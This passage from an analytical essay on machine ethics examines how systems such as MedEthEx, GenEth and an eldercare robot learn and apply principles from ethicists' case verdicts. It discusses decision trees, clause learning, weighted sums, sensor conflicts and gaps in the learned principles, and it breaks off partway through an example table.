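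The robot computes them with a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in an answer. Each question is about one perception, and the final answer is a degree. The project's ethicist supplied examples that pair a situation with its action matrix, and a learning program built a tree from them. Such programs typically find the question that best separates examples with different answers, divide the examples by it, and repeat this within each group until all the examples in a group have the same answer.

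A tree can cover many situations from few examples because it ignores perceptions that make no difference. Liao and colleagues also give a matrix for a low battery, in which charging scores 2 for readiness instead of 1. A tree that tests only whether the battery is low would fit both matrices, so two examples would be enough to set charging's readiness score in all 1,024 situations.

A tree also ignores perceptions that matter if the examples don't show that they matter. For example, if the patient has been moving about normally in every example of a refusal, the tree won't test for immobility. It will assign the same degrees when a patient who refuses his medicine has also been sitting still for hours, although a nurse would suspect that this patient was ill.

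### What an auditor would have to check

Anderson and Anderson recommend principles partly because people can audit them. The principle itself can be audited, since ten clauses with seven bounds each make only 70 numbers, which a careful reader can get through in an afternoon. But the degrees that the principle compares come from the tree, and very probably no one has looked at most of them.

Changing one score by a single degree can change what the robot does. In the refusal matrix, warning and notifying both score 1 for minimising harm, and the robot warns the patient because that violates his autonomy less. One could reasonably argue that notifying should score 2, since it brings a nurse straight away, while a warning only threatens to. The robot would then notify the nurse immediately. One of the ten clauses makes an action preferable if it is one degree better on harm, however much worse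 it is for autonomy, provided that it is not too much worse on three of the other duties. An auditor who read only the principle would see this clause but would not know when it applied.

The degrees also have weaker backing than the principle, because the principle comes from cases on which ethicists agree, while the tree comes from examples from the project's own ethicist. A second ethicist could score the same situations independently, and the differences would show where the table depends on one person's opinion.

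Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some property, does not remove the problem. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), work by Louise Dennis and colleagues shows that verification can prove that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. Such a proof for the eldercare robot would take the degrees as given, so it would hold whether notifying scored 1 or 2.

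Auditors can make the job manageable by reading the tree's branches instead of the table it generates, since one branch may cover hundreds of situations. They can also have a program change each degree by one and list the changes that alter the robot's choice. People would then need to closely check only the degrees on that list.

### When the sensors contradict each other

The original version of the agent treats every perception as a fact. If the sensors report both "low battery" and "fully charged", it cannot detect the conflict, because this combination is one of the 1,024 and the tree produces a matrix for every combination. The matrix then depends on which perception the tree happens to test. Charging scores 2 for readiness if the tree tests whether the battery is low, but 1 if it tests whether the battery is full, although both tests fit the same two examples equally well.

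Liao and colleagues deal with this by letting the agent reason about its perceptions before it looks up a matrix. In their example the patient has again refused his medicine, both battery reports have come in, and there is an eleventh perception, that the battery is abnormal, which is also true. Three rules apply:

1. If the battery is low, it is not fully charged.
2. If the battery is fully charged and is not abnormal, it is not low.
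3. The battery is abnormal.

The agent starts by assuming that the battery is low, that it is full, and that it is not abnormal, and gives up any assumption that an accepted argument contradicts. Rule 3 has no conditions, so nothing can defeat it, and the agent must give up the assumption that the battery is not abnormal. Rule 2 depends on that assumption, so it no longer applies, and no acceptable argument remains against the report of a low battery. The agent accepts that report and, by rule 1, rejects the report of a full battery.

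With this correction, three of the 42 degrees in the refusal matrix change, all for readiness. Charging rises from 1 to 2, and reminding and engaging fall from −1 to −2. "Seek task" stays at −1, although a robot with a low battery presumably has as much reason to avoid that trip as any other. Warning the patient is still the best action, so the faulty sensor would not have changed the robot's choice here.

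The rules sensibly favour the low reading. If the battery is wrongly classified as low, the robot makes an unnecessary trip to the charger, but if it is wrongly classified as full, the robot may stop working when a patient needs it, so writing such a rule involves a moral choice as well as a technical one.

The method settles this conflict only because the agent already knows that the battery is abnormal. Without rule 3, the low reading would defeat the full one by rule 1, the full reading would defeat the low one by rule 2, and the agent would have no justified situation to act on. Evidence of the fault therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a voltage check. The method also can't correct a mistaken perception unless another perception contradicts it. If the robot mishears a patient who is talking to a neighbour and records a refusal, no other perception conflicts with it, and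 the mistake enters the matrix.

### What true-or-false perceptions leave out

A speech recogniser might assign a probability of 55 per cent, or 99 per cent, to the patient having refused. The robot has to record both as "refused medication: true", so the two cases have identical matrices. A designer could keep the uncertainty by averaging the matrices for "refused" and "not refused", weighted by probability, but this would produce fractional degrees, and the principle's bounds come from cases scored in whole numbers.

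True-or-false statements also leave out how likely an action is to lead to each outcome. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) observe that most work in machine ethics either treats the results of actions as certain or maximises expected utility, and they build a planner that attaches probabilities to outcomes. In their test case Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will not get more for two hours. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes his neighbour Carla's insulin without permission, he has a 0.75 chance of surviving, but she has a 0.25 chance of dying. A list of true-or-false statements could record only that somebody may die either way. However, the planner takes the current state of the world as known, so it would not help a robot that had misheard its patient.

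The robot's perceptions contain very little history. "Reminded", "warned" and "ignored warning" are a sort of memory, but they don't record how often something happened or how long ago, so a patient's first refusal in a year looks the same as his fifth in a row. "Refused medication" also covers both the resident who told ETHEL he would take his medicine later and the one who said nothing. ETHEL can respond to them differently because, in Anderson and Anderson's story, it gives each task its own duty profile and adjusts the profile when the resident postpones the dose. The simulated medication robot of Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) records more, including the number of missed doses and follow-up reminders and a grade for how much the medicine matters.

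A patient's feelings and intentions are even harder to describe, because no sensor measures them directly. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, train a language model to talk with people who have dementia, and they treat the patient's distress and resistance to care as hidden. Fixed rules estimate each on a scale from 0 to 3 from the patient's words and behaviour. For example, crying, groaning or covering the ears puts distress at 3. The training rewards the change from one turn to the next, so a caregiver model that reduces distress from 3 to 1 earns 2 points and is not penalised for the patient's initial distress. The patient in this work is another language model that labels its own behaviour, whereas a real robot would first have to recognise behaviour such as crying.

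Two true-or-false perceptions can distinguish four levels, so each of these scales could be represented by a pair of them. Adding distress and resistance would therefore take four more perceptions. The eldercare robot would then have 2^14 = 16,384 situations and 688,128 degrees. Its ethicist would also need to supply examples showing when distress matters and when it does not.

Even a perfect measure of distress would not show why a patient refuses medication. Ramanayake and Nallur assume that a resident who misses a dose does so intentionally. In MedEthEx, the reason matters because the score for respecting autonomy depends on whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. None of the eldercare robot's ten perceptions covers the reason for a refusal, so notifying the nurse afterward scores −2 for autonomy whether the patient has thought carefully about the medicine or believes that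 the pill is poison.

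## Learning from judged cases which duty should prevail

After a patient refuses, the robot's matrix shows that warning the patient would prevent harm better than going back to wait, but would respect autonomy less. These degrees alone do not settle the conflict between the two duties, so the robot also needs a test for which difference matters more. The Andersons have a program learn this test from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions.

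The program uses inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which applies the method to legal decisions, describes it as learning logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Anderson and Anderson chose the method partly because it needs few examples, and ethicists agree on few cases. They also wanted a result that people could read.

### How verdicts become clauses

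The method has five steps:

1. Take two actions that ethicists have compared, and subtract the duty profile of the worse action from that of the better one. The resulting list of duty differentials is a positive case, which the test must accept.
2. Swap the two actions, which reverses every sign. This mirror image is a negative case. The test must reject it, because accepting it would mean preferring the worse action.
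3. Start with one clause whose lower bounds are all as low as the scale allows. It accepts every case, positive or negative.
4. Raise the bounds until the clause accepts no negative case.
5. If the clause now rejects some positive cases too, add another clause with the lowest possible bounds, and raise them until it accepts no negative case but at least one of the positive cases left over. Repeat until some clause accepts each positive case.

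Anderson and colleagues took the idea of moving between cases and principles from John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons' popular account in Philosophy Now, describes the method as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and repeating until principle and intuition agree.

The program carries out only half of Rawls's method, which lets people revise either their principles or their judgements. A person might drop a judgement because it clashed with an attractive principle. The program nearly always revises the principle instead, because clauses can fit almost any set of verdicts. Suppose ethicists say that a nurse should accept a well-informed refusal that risks severe harm, but should challenge an equally well-informed refusal that risks none. No set of clauses fits both verdicts,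 because any clause that favours accepting the first refusal also favours accepting the second. Clauses fail only in conflicts of this kind, where an action is rejected in one case even though it compares at least as well with its alternative, on every duty, as an action approved in another. If an ethicist is prejudiced about one case, the program will usually find a clause that fits the prejudice. A perfect fit to the training cases is therefore weak evidence that a principle is right, and the principle has to be tested on new cases.

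Some researchers would have AI systems reason directly from judged cases, without deriving a general principle from them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a proposal to give AI systems a repository of such cases to use as lawyers use precedents. Its supporters argue that people can agree on particular cases even when they can't agree on a general principle or its meaning. Anderson and Anderson rejected this kind of case-based reasoning because they wanted a short statement of what matters ethically and how the considerations relate, which a collection of precedents doesn't provide.

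### MedEthEx from four cases to four clauses

MedEthEx, the adviser for health care workers, learned its principle from four cases in which a patient refused treatment. Three have appeared already: the man whose religion forbids the antibiotic that would save him, the man who believes false rumours about a medicine for a passing virus, and the cancer patient who has convinced himself that he is well. The fourth patient has a very large benign growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. He refuses simple, safe surgery that could transform his life, and his doctor believes he is refusing because he is depressed.

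The verdicts came from the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist. In the table, each group of three numbers gives non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, in that order.

| Refused treatment | Try again | Accept refusal | Right action | Right action minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
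| Virus medicine | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| Facial surgery | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The last column holds the four positive cases. Reversing the signs gives the negative ones: (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2). From these eight lists, the program learned four clauses, one for each patient:

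| Clause learned from | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Virus medicine | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Facial surgery | −4 | 3 | −2 |

A bound of −4 is no restriction, since no differential can be lower. One action is preferable to another if it meets all three bounds in at least one row.

Every bound is the lowest whole number that excludes the negative cases it must rule out. The antibiotic clause has to accept (−4, −4, 3). No negative case has an autonomy differential above 2, so a bound of 3 on autonomy excludes them all and the other duties can stay unrestricted. The virus clause needs all three bounds. Its bound on non-maleficence excludes (−2, −2, 2), its bound on beneficence excludes (0, −4, 2), and its bound on autonomy excludes the other two. In the chemotherapy clause, requiring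 at least 1 on non-maleficence excludes every negative case except (4, 4, −3), which the bound on autonomy excludes. The surgery clause works in the same way, with beneficence in place of non-maleficence.

The worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and the patient stands to suffer any harm or lose a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it.

This rule gives exactly one answer in each of the 18 possible cases. The worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, the worker accepts the two in which there is no threat of harm and the treatment would bring little or no benefit, and challenges the remaining seven.

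### How much the four cases prove

Four cases were enough to cover all 18, which Anderson and colleagues present as support for their approach. But most of that coverage needs no learning program. If a worker should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, he should also accept one that harms the patient less. If he should challenge the cancer patient, he should also challenge an equally confused patient who has more to lose. We can settle 16 of the 18 cases this way, by reasoning from a judged case to one that is at least as strong on every duty.

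In the other two cases, a patient whose decision is not fully autonomous refuses a treatment that would prevent harm but not improve their quality of life. The harm is moderate in one case and severe in the other. None of the four patients is in that position, because the cancer patient loses some benefit as well as suffering some harm. The program recommends trying again in both cases only because it left beneficence unrestricted in the chemotherapy clause. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their program favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, and that its generalisations from a case can be "somewhat speculative".

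They conclude that the learned principle supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them, but the four training cases do not show this. A rule that gives harm and lost benefit equal importance gets all four cases right. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, this rule adds the degrees of harm and lost benefit and challenges the refusal if the total is 2 or more. The total is 1 for the virus patient and 2 for both the cancer patient and the man with the growth. The rule differs from MedEthEx on only one of the 18 cases, the refusal that risks moderate harm and no loss of benefit. A verdict on that case would do more to test Ross's view than the four verdicts the program learned from.

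### Why not give each duty a weight?

Anderson and colleagues rejected a simpler design for MedEthEx, which would give every duty a fixed weight, multiply each degree by its duty's weight, and choose the action with the highest total. They considered fixed weights not expressive enough. Some later papers nevertheless describe MedEthEx as working this way. For example, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) write in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* that it computes a weighted sum of duty satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues don't prove in their article that fixed weights are inadequate, but the proof follows from their table of cases.

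Let a, b and c be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, none of them negative. The right action must have the higher total in every case, which for two of the patients means:

- Antibiotic: −4a − 4b + 3c > 0, so 3c > 4(a + b).
- Chemotherapy: 2a + 2b − 2c > 0, so a + b > c.

Multiplying the chemotherapy condition by 4 gives 4(a + b) > 4c. Together with the antibiotic condition, this requires 3c > 4c, which is impossible if c is positive. And c must be positive, because the virus case requires c > b and the surgery case requires 2b > c, and both can hold only if b and c are positive.

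The moral reason for the failure is that the two cases require different weights for autonomy. The weight must be low enough for a modest loss to override the cancer patient's muddled refusal, but high enough for the religious patient's refusal to stand even though he will probably die.

The proof depends on the scale, however, a point that Anderson and colleagues do not raise. MedEthEx gives 2 for following a fully autonomous wish and 1 for following one that is not. Nothing in the definitions says that the former is only twice as good. Suppose that it scores 5 instead. The autonomy differential in the antibiotic case rises from 3 to 6, and the weights 0.7, 0.6 and 1 now give the right action the higher total in every training case:

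| Refused treatment | Weighted total of the right action minus the other |
|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −2.8 − 2.4 + 6 = 0.8 |
| Virus medicine | −1.2 + 2 = 0.8 |
| Chemotherapy | 1.4 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.6 |
| Facial surgery | 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 |

With any score above 3, some set of weights fits the four training cases. With a score of 5, the weights above also agree with MedEthEx on 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is again the refusal that risks moderate harm alone, where preventing the harm counts for 1.4 and autonomy counts for 2. Matching all 18 cases requires a score above 5, such as 6 with weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1.

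So the four cases prove only that a sum fails on the particular scale the designers chose, not that duties combine in a way no sum can capture. Clauses still have an advantage, because they give the same verdicts whether the score is 2, 5 or 6, and a designer who uses them doesn't need to know how much better one level of autonomy is than the next. A designer who uses weights also has to adjust them whenever the stakes grow. If the scale for harm went up to 10, a weighted sum would start to override autonomous refusals again unless someone raised the score for autonomy too. Hooker and Kim found much the same difficulty with the 10,000 shareholders.

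Other designers have nevertheless built systems that learn numerical weights. METHAD, a project to build an adviser on medical ethics, represents a case as a network of connected nodes and updates it repeatedly until it stabilises. A genetic algorithm sets the connection weights. It starts with random guesses, keeps those whose answers are closest to the ethicists', and combines them to produce better ones. The network can represent relationships that a plain sum can't, but its weights can't be restated as a claim that a doctor could dispute.

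Anderson and Anderson give this kind of reason for avoiding support vector machines, a statistical method whose models provide almost no insight into their decisions. They also considered decision trees, which fill in the eldercare robot's matrices. A tree learned from their driving cases covered fewer new cases than the clauses did and was harder to understand.

### GenEth and the driver who drifts

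GenEth applies the same method to any dilemma with two possible actions. Its main example is a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. GenEth adds duties as the ethicist enters cases, so its clauses grow longer.

In the first driving case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist says the car should leave the driver alone. The relevant duties are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores 1, −1 and −1, and leaving the driver alone scores 1, −1 and 1. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and its mirror image is (0, 0, −2). Degrees range from −1 to 1, so the lowest possible differential is −2 and the program starts with the bounds (−2, −2, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy by one step, to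 −1, excludes the mirror image. The first principle is therefore that an action is preferable if it is no more than one degree worse for the driver's autonomy.

That conclusion is very broad for a single case, and the next case contradicts it. The driver keeps going in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take control. Taking control now scores 1, 1 and −1, and leaving the driver alone scores 1, −1 and 1. The positive case is (0, 2, −2), and the negative case reverses the signs to give (0, −2, 2). The existing principle gets both wrong because it depends only on autonomy.

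GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2). It now has two negative cases to exclude, so it raises the bounds on lane-keeping and autonomy to −1. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), accepts leaving control with the driver who avoids the object, but not taking control from the driver who drifts. GenEth therefore adds a second clause, (−2, 1, −2), which accepts any action that is at least one degree better at staying in lane. Together the two clauses fit both verdicts.

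Later cases change the principle by different amounts. The case of a driver speeding to a hospital adds two duties, staying within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to persons, but the existing clauses already give the right verdict. The case of the bale of hay, with another vehicle close behind, widens the scale and requires the program to add a third clause. The ethicist also enters two cases in which the car should take control from the driver. In one, the driver is far over the speed limit for no good reason. In the other, the driver has not begun to brake although there is a person in front of the car and no room to change lanes.

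From all six cases, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if its duty differentials meet any of these conditions:

- Staying in lane is at least 1.
- Preventing a collision is at least 1.
- Preventing imminent harm is at least 1.
- Keeping within the speed limit is at least 1, and preventing imminent harm is at least −1.
- Staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm are all at least −1.

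The condition on speeding is the best example of what the method can do. An action that reduces speeding is preferable unless it makes harm to a person more likely by two degrees or more. This exception stops the car from taking over when a driver is speeding to the hospital, and the program learned it from the verdicts without anyone specifying it.

### Where the principle overreaches

Suppose a person is standing in the road, and the car can either stay in its lane and hit them or leave the lane and spare them. Staying scores 1 for lane-keeping and −1 for preventing harm, leaving scores −1 and 1, and the two actions score equally on the other duties. Staying is better by 2 on lane-keeping, which meets the condition about lanes, and leaving is better by 2 on preventing harm, which meets the condition about harm. Because each action is preferable to the other under some clause, the principle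 doesn't determine which to choose, though no competent ethicist would find the choice difficult.

This happens because none of the six cases sets lane-keeping against harm. Nothing in the cases required the program to restrict harm in the lane clause, so it left that bound at its minimum. In effect, no amount of harm matters as long as the car stays in lane. The same problem affects preventing a collision when paired with any of the other four duties, and staying in lane when paired with keeping within the speed limit. For example, the principle does not determine whether the car should leave its lane to avoid a collision, or whether it should accept a collision to avoid hurting someone.

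The ethicist can repair the first of these gaps by adding the missing case of the person in the road. If the ethicist judges that the car should leave the lane, the reverse preference, staying in the lane, becomes a negative case that the lane clause wrongly accepts. The smallest repair is to require that preventing harm also be at least −1 in that clause. The clause then still accepts the drifting driver case but no longer gives the car a reason to stay in its lane and hit someone. The other five gaps remain until the ethicist judges cases that cover them.

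Anderson and Anderson warn that their principle comes from relatively few cases, and that it does not cover everything an assisted driving system should do or all the ways the behaviours it does cover can interact. They expect further cases to refine it. GenEth helps by suggesting what type of case to enter next. Another obvious way to find candidates would be to search for pairs of actions where each satisfies a clause of the principle when compared with the other.

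Such a search would not catch firm but wrong answers. For example, a driver might be rushing a passenger to hospital at an extreme speed, so that taking control scores 2 for the speed limit and leaving the driver alone scores −2. If the other degrees are the same as in the original hospital case, leaving the driver alone meets the condition about harm, and taking control meets none. The car will therefore not intervene, however fast the driver goes, unless somebody also scores the danger to other people on the road. Some ethicists might endorse that answer, but the program reached it without any ethicist having judged the case.

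MedEthEx's principle has similar gaps outside its 18 cases. In all of those cases, harm and benefit favour the same action. They would conflict if a confused patient refused a treatment that would greatly improve his life but has some harmful side effects. Trying again might score −1, 2 and −1, and accepting the refusal 1, −2 and 1. Accepting satisfies the chemotherapy clause and trying again satisfies the surgery clause, so the principle gives no verdict. This is a limited problem for an adviser, which can leave the decision to the health care worker, but a car or a care robot has to do something.

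### Learning from facts instead of degrees

For all these principles, someone must score the actions first. In Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri's *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (2022), a robot instead learns rules directly from facts about the people involved. The rules are written in answer set programming, a logic language in which a rule can depend on the program being unable to derive a particular statement. A rule can therefore state what normally holds and still allow exceptions.

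The robot, Hal, works in a care home where many residents are diabetic. Carla asks it to take some insulin from Dave for her. Hal has not met this situation before, so it consults its human teacher, Robin. Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, because taking his insulin would harm him if he is.

The training data consist of six observations of people who have insulin. In three of them Hal has the information that the person is not diabetic, and the teacher's verdict is that taking the insulin is not unethical. In the other three Hal has no such information, and the verdict is that taking it is unethical. The learning program then works in three steps. It collects the verdicts it has to explain, which are the three "unethical" ones. For each of them, it writes the most detailed rule that the facts support, such as that taking insulin from person 1 at time 1 is unethical if person 1 is not known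 to be free of diabetes. Finally, it replaces the particular people and times with variables and keeps the simplest rule that fits every verdict:

unethical(take insulin from V at time T) ← person(V), time(T), not notdiabetic(V, T)

The double negative makes the rule cautious. Taking someone's insulin is unethical unless Hal has information that the person isn't diabetic, so Hal leaves the insulin alone when the person's condition is unknown. The eldercare robot has no such safeguard, because it treats any missing perception as false. But the caution in Hal's rule comes from the vocabulary the designers supplied. If they had given the program the fact "diabetic" instead of "not diabetic", it could have learned that taking insulin is unethical only when the person is known to be diabetic, and Hal would then take it from anyone whose condition was unknown.

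Hal's other rule is that a resident who has tested positive for COVID-19 should not go out. Dyoub and colleagues describe Hal applying it to Sara, who wants to go to the gym two days after a positive test. The rule does not quite support this, because it refers to being positive at the time of going out, and in the training data one resident is positive at one moment and free to go out at the next. To apply the rule to Sara, Hal also needs to assume that a positive result still counts two days later, which it has not been taught.

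Rules of this kind can also change as verdicts arrive. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, train a customer service chatbot one case at a time. In the first case, the chatbot claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks the answer as unethical. The program then learns the rule that every answer is unethical. After the trainer accepts an answer backed by evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. Later the trainer rejects an answer that plays on the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, but accepts one that plays on emotions without spreading a false belief. The program then adds a rule against spreading false beliefs. Like GenEth, it generalises too far at first and corrects this with later cases.

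Hal can learn without anyone deciding whether losing insulin is a harm of degree 1 or 2, and its rules are easy to explain to a resident. But they classify one action at a time as unethical or not, and the insulin rule leaves out Carla, so the verdict is the same even if she will die without insulin and Dave can easily spare some. The teacher could add an exception for emergencies, but would need more exceptions for smaller dangers to Carla and greater dangers to Dave. The Andersons' clauses handle such trade-offs by comparing degrees, but someone has to supply those degrees.

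### Recent work on learning from few verdicts

Newer versions of inductive logic programming address two limitations of these systems. GenEth has to fit every case it is given, so a single mistaken verdict either adds a clause or distorts the others. *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) uses a framework called learning from answer sets, which handles unreliable examples by attaching a penalty to each. The program can accept the penalty and leave an odd verdict unexplained when fitting it would make the rules much more complicated. A designer could set each penalty according to how many ethicists agreed on the verdict. Anderson and Anderson had already suggested that the size of the majority might determine how certain a clause is. With only four or six cases, though, no program can distinguish a mistaken verdict from the only example of a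 genuine exception.

The other limitation is that Hal cannot compare actions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) applies ILASP, a learning program from the same family, to people's preferences. It explains that the program cannot learn which of two acceptable outcomes is better from examples of what is and isn't acceptable. It needs examples that rank outcomes, and ethicists provide these when they judge a pair of actions. From such examples it can learn weak constraints, which are rules that a solution may break for a penalty. A care robot trained this way could handle both exceptions and trade-offs, but its designer would be using weights again.

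Other researchers have responded to the shortage of verdicts by writing the rules themselves. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, return to the patient who refuses medicine. Their system could learn rules from data if there were any, but for now experts write them. The system rates the risk of physical harm from the severity of the patient's condition and the patient's mental state. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again now if it is high.

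These rules give a different answer from MedEthEx in the antibiotic case. The religious patient is gravely ill but mentally well, which the rules class as medium risk, so the robot would try again later, whereas MedEthEx would accept his decision. The experts' rules have no input for whether a refusal is autonomous. A good mental state lowers the estimated risk but does not make the patient's decision final.

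Written rules do make some checks easier. Dyoub and Lisi convert their rules into a network that a program can search for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. They then compare the network with a reference model drawn up with experts in the field. The comparison showed that their rules had left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After they added these, one check still failed because the system supported "try again later" with a strength of 0.64 in a case where the reference required more than 0.7. A designer could test learned clauses against a reference in the same way, and the case of the person in the road would have failed that test immediately.

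Baldi and colleagues take up the same dilemma but assign weights only to facts, such as the risk to the patient, and not to ethical principles. In their example, the patient is severely ill and has reduced mental capacity. The risk has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9, because the patient is very reluctant, so the system slightly favours not giving the medicine and leaves the final decision to a person. MedEthEx would have the worker try to change this patient's mind, since the refusal is not fully autonomous and the harm is serious, though persuasion does not go as far as giving medicine to someone who refuses it. The weight for reluctance measures how strongly the patient objects, while MedEthEx's degree depends on how well the patient understands, so Baldi and colleagues' system would defer more to a delirious patient who shouts than to a calm one with good reasons.

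A robot could also collect verdicts as it needs them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system called LAJIMA, which learns its user's preferences by sorting dilemmas into types and asking the user when it meets one. Ethicists then don't have to judge cases that never come up. The system would also have alerted someone to the conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm, but too late for a car already moving towards a person. However, the agent learns the user's judgement rather than the consensus of ethicists that the Andersons want, and a user may simply prefer whatever is convenient.

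*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) reduces the work of writing rules by having a language model draft them from broad principles such as beneficence and privacy. A person then reviews the drafts and decides which rules have priority. This requires judging general rules in advance, which the Andersons' method was meant to spare the ethicist. For example, a rule that tells a car to stay in its lane looks sensible, and a reviewer might well approve it without thinking of a case where someone is in the road.

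## Selecting an action and explaining the choice

After a patient refuses his medicine, the robot has to pick one of the six actions in its matrix. It compares them two at a time using the ten clauses of its learned principle, and an action passes a clause if its duty differentials meet all seven lower bounds. Liao and colleagues give the bounds as follows:

| Clause | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Minimise non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
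|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

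As in MedEthEx's clauses, a bound of −4 is no restriction. Clause 7, for example, requires an action to be at least one degree better on harm and no worse on immobility. The action may be up to one degree worse on commitments, up to two degrees worse on doing good, and worse by any amount on readiness, non-interaction and autonomy.

Clause 5 is different because an action can pass it without being better at anything, even if it is one degree worse on readiness. Two actions with identical profiles each pass clause 5 against the other, so passing a clause only means being "preferable (or equal)", in Liao and colleagues' words. To be strictly preferred, an action must pass a clause and its rival must pass none against it.

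### Ranking the six actions after a refusal

Warning the patient and notifying the overseer have the same degrees for six of the seven duties. For autonomy, warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2, so the differential is −1 − (−2) = 1. The table shows the same subtraction for each neighbouring pair in the final ranking, with the duties in the same order as above:

| Comparison | Duty differentials | Clauses passed |
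|---|---|---|
| Warn minus notify | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 and 5 |
| Notify minus seek task | 0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0 | 7 |
| Seek task minus charge | 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Charge minus engage | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Engage minus remind | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 and 8 |

Reversing the signs in any row gives values that satisfy no clause. The ranking is therefore warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind, so the robot warns the patient.

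Liao and colleagues get the same ranking but make a small error. They list both clause 5 and clause 8 as supporting charging over engaging, but clause 8 requires an advantage of at least one degree on commitments, where both actions score 0.

The ranking also holds for the ten pairs of actions that are not neighbours, which comparing neighbours alone does not always guarantee. In all 15 pairs, the higher-ranked action passes at least one clause against the lower, and the lower passes none against the higher. The robot will therefore warn the patient whatever order it compares the actions in.

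The clauses also give the right answer for the matrix that Anderson and colleagues published for the moment when a dose is due. Reminding the patient is two degrees better on commitments than each of the other five actions, and it satisfies clause 8 when compared with any of them. None of the five satisfies a clause when compared with reminding, because no clause allows a loss of two degrees on commitments. Warning and notifying rank lowest because the robot does not yet expect harm and both would intrude on the patient.

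### When the starting order decides

Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation, which sorts actions into groups ranked by ethical preference. In a transitive relation, if action A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The relation defined by the eldercare robot's principle is not transitive.

Suppose actions A, B and C have the same degrees except for readiness, where they score 1, 0 and −1. By clause 5, C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, because a difference of one degree is too small to matter. But C is two degrees worse than A, and no clause makes it at least as good as A. The three actions can't be sorted into ranked groups, because B is equal to both A and C, which are not equal to each other.

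This can affect what the robot does. Suppose a sorting routine compares neighbours in a list and swaps them only if the second is strictly preferable. If the list starts in the order −1, 0, 1, the routine makes no swaps and leaves the worst action first, whereas starting with 1, 0, −1 keeps the best action first.

Other sorting routines would behave differently, but none is reliable here. The Andersons wrote GenEth in Common Lisp. According to the language's reference manual, in LispWorks' *Function SORT, STABLE-SORT*, the comparison test must be true only when one item strictly precedes the other. If the test does not represent a consistent total order, the items will be "scrambled in some unpredictable way". The principle fails the first requirement because of clause 5. Testing for strict preference would fix that, but the three readiness scores would still not form a consistent order.

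Strict preferences can even go round in a circle. Take three actions that differ only in these degrees:

| Action | Minimise harm | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

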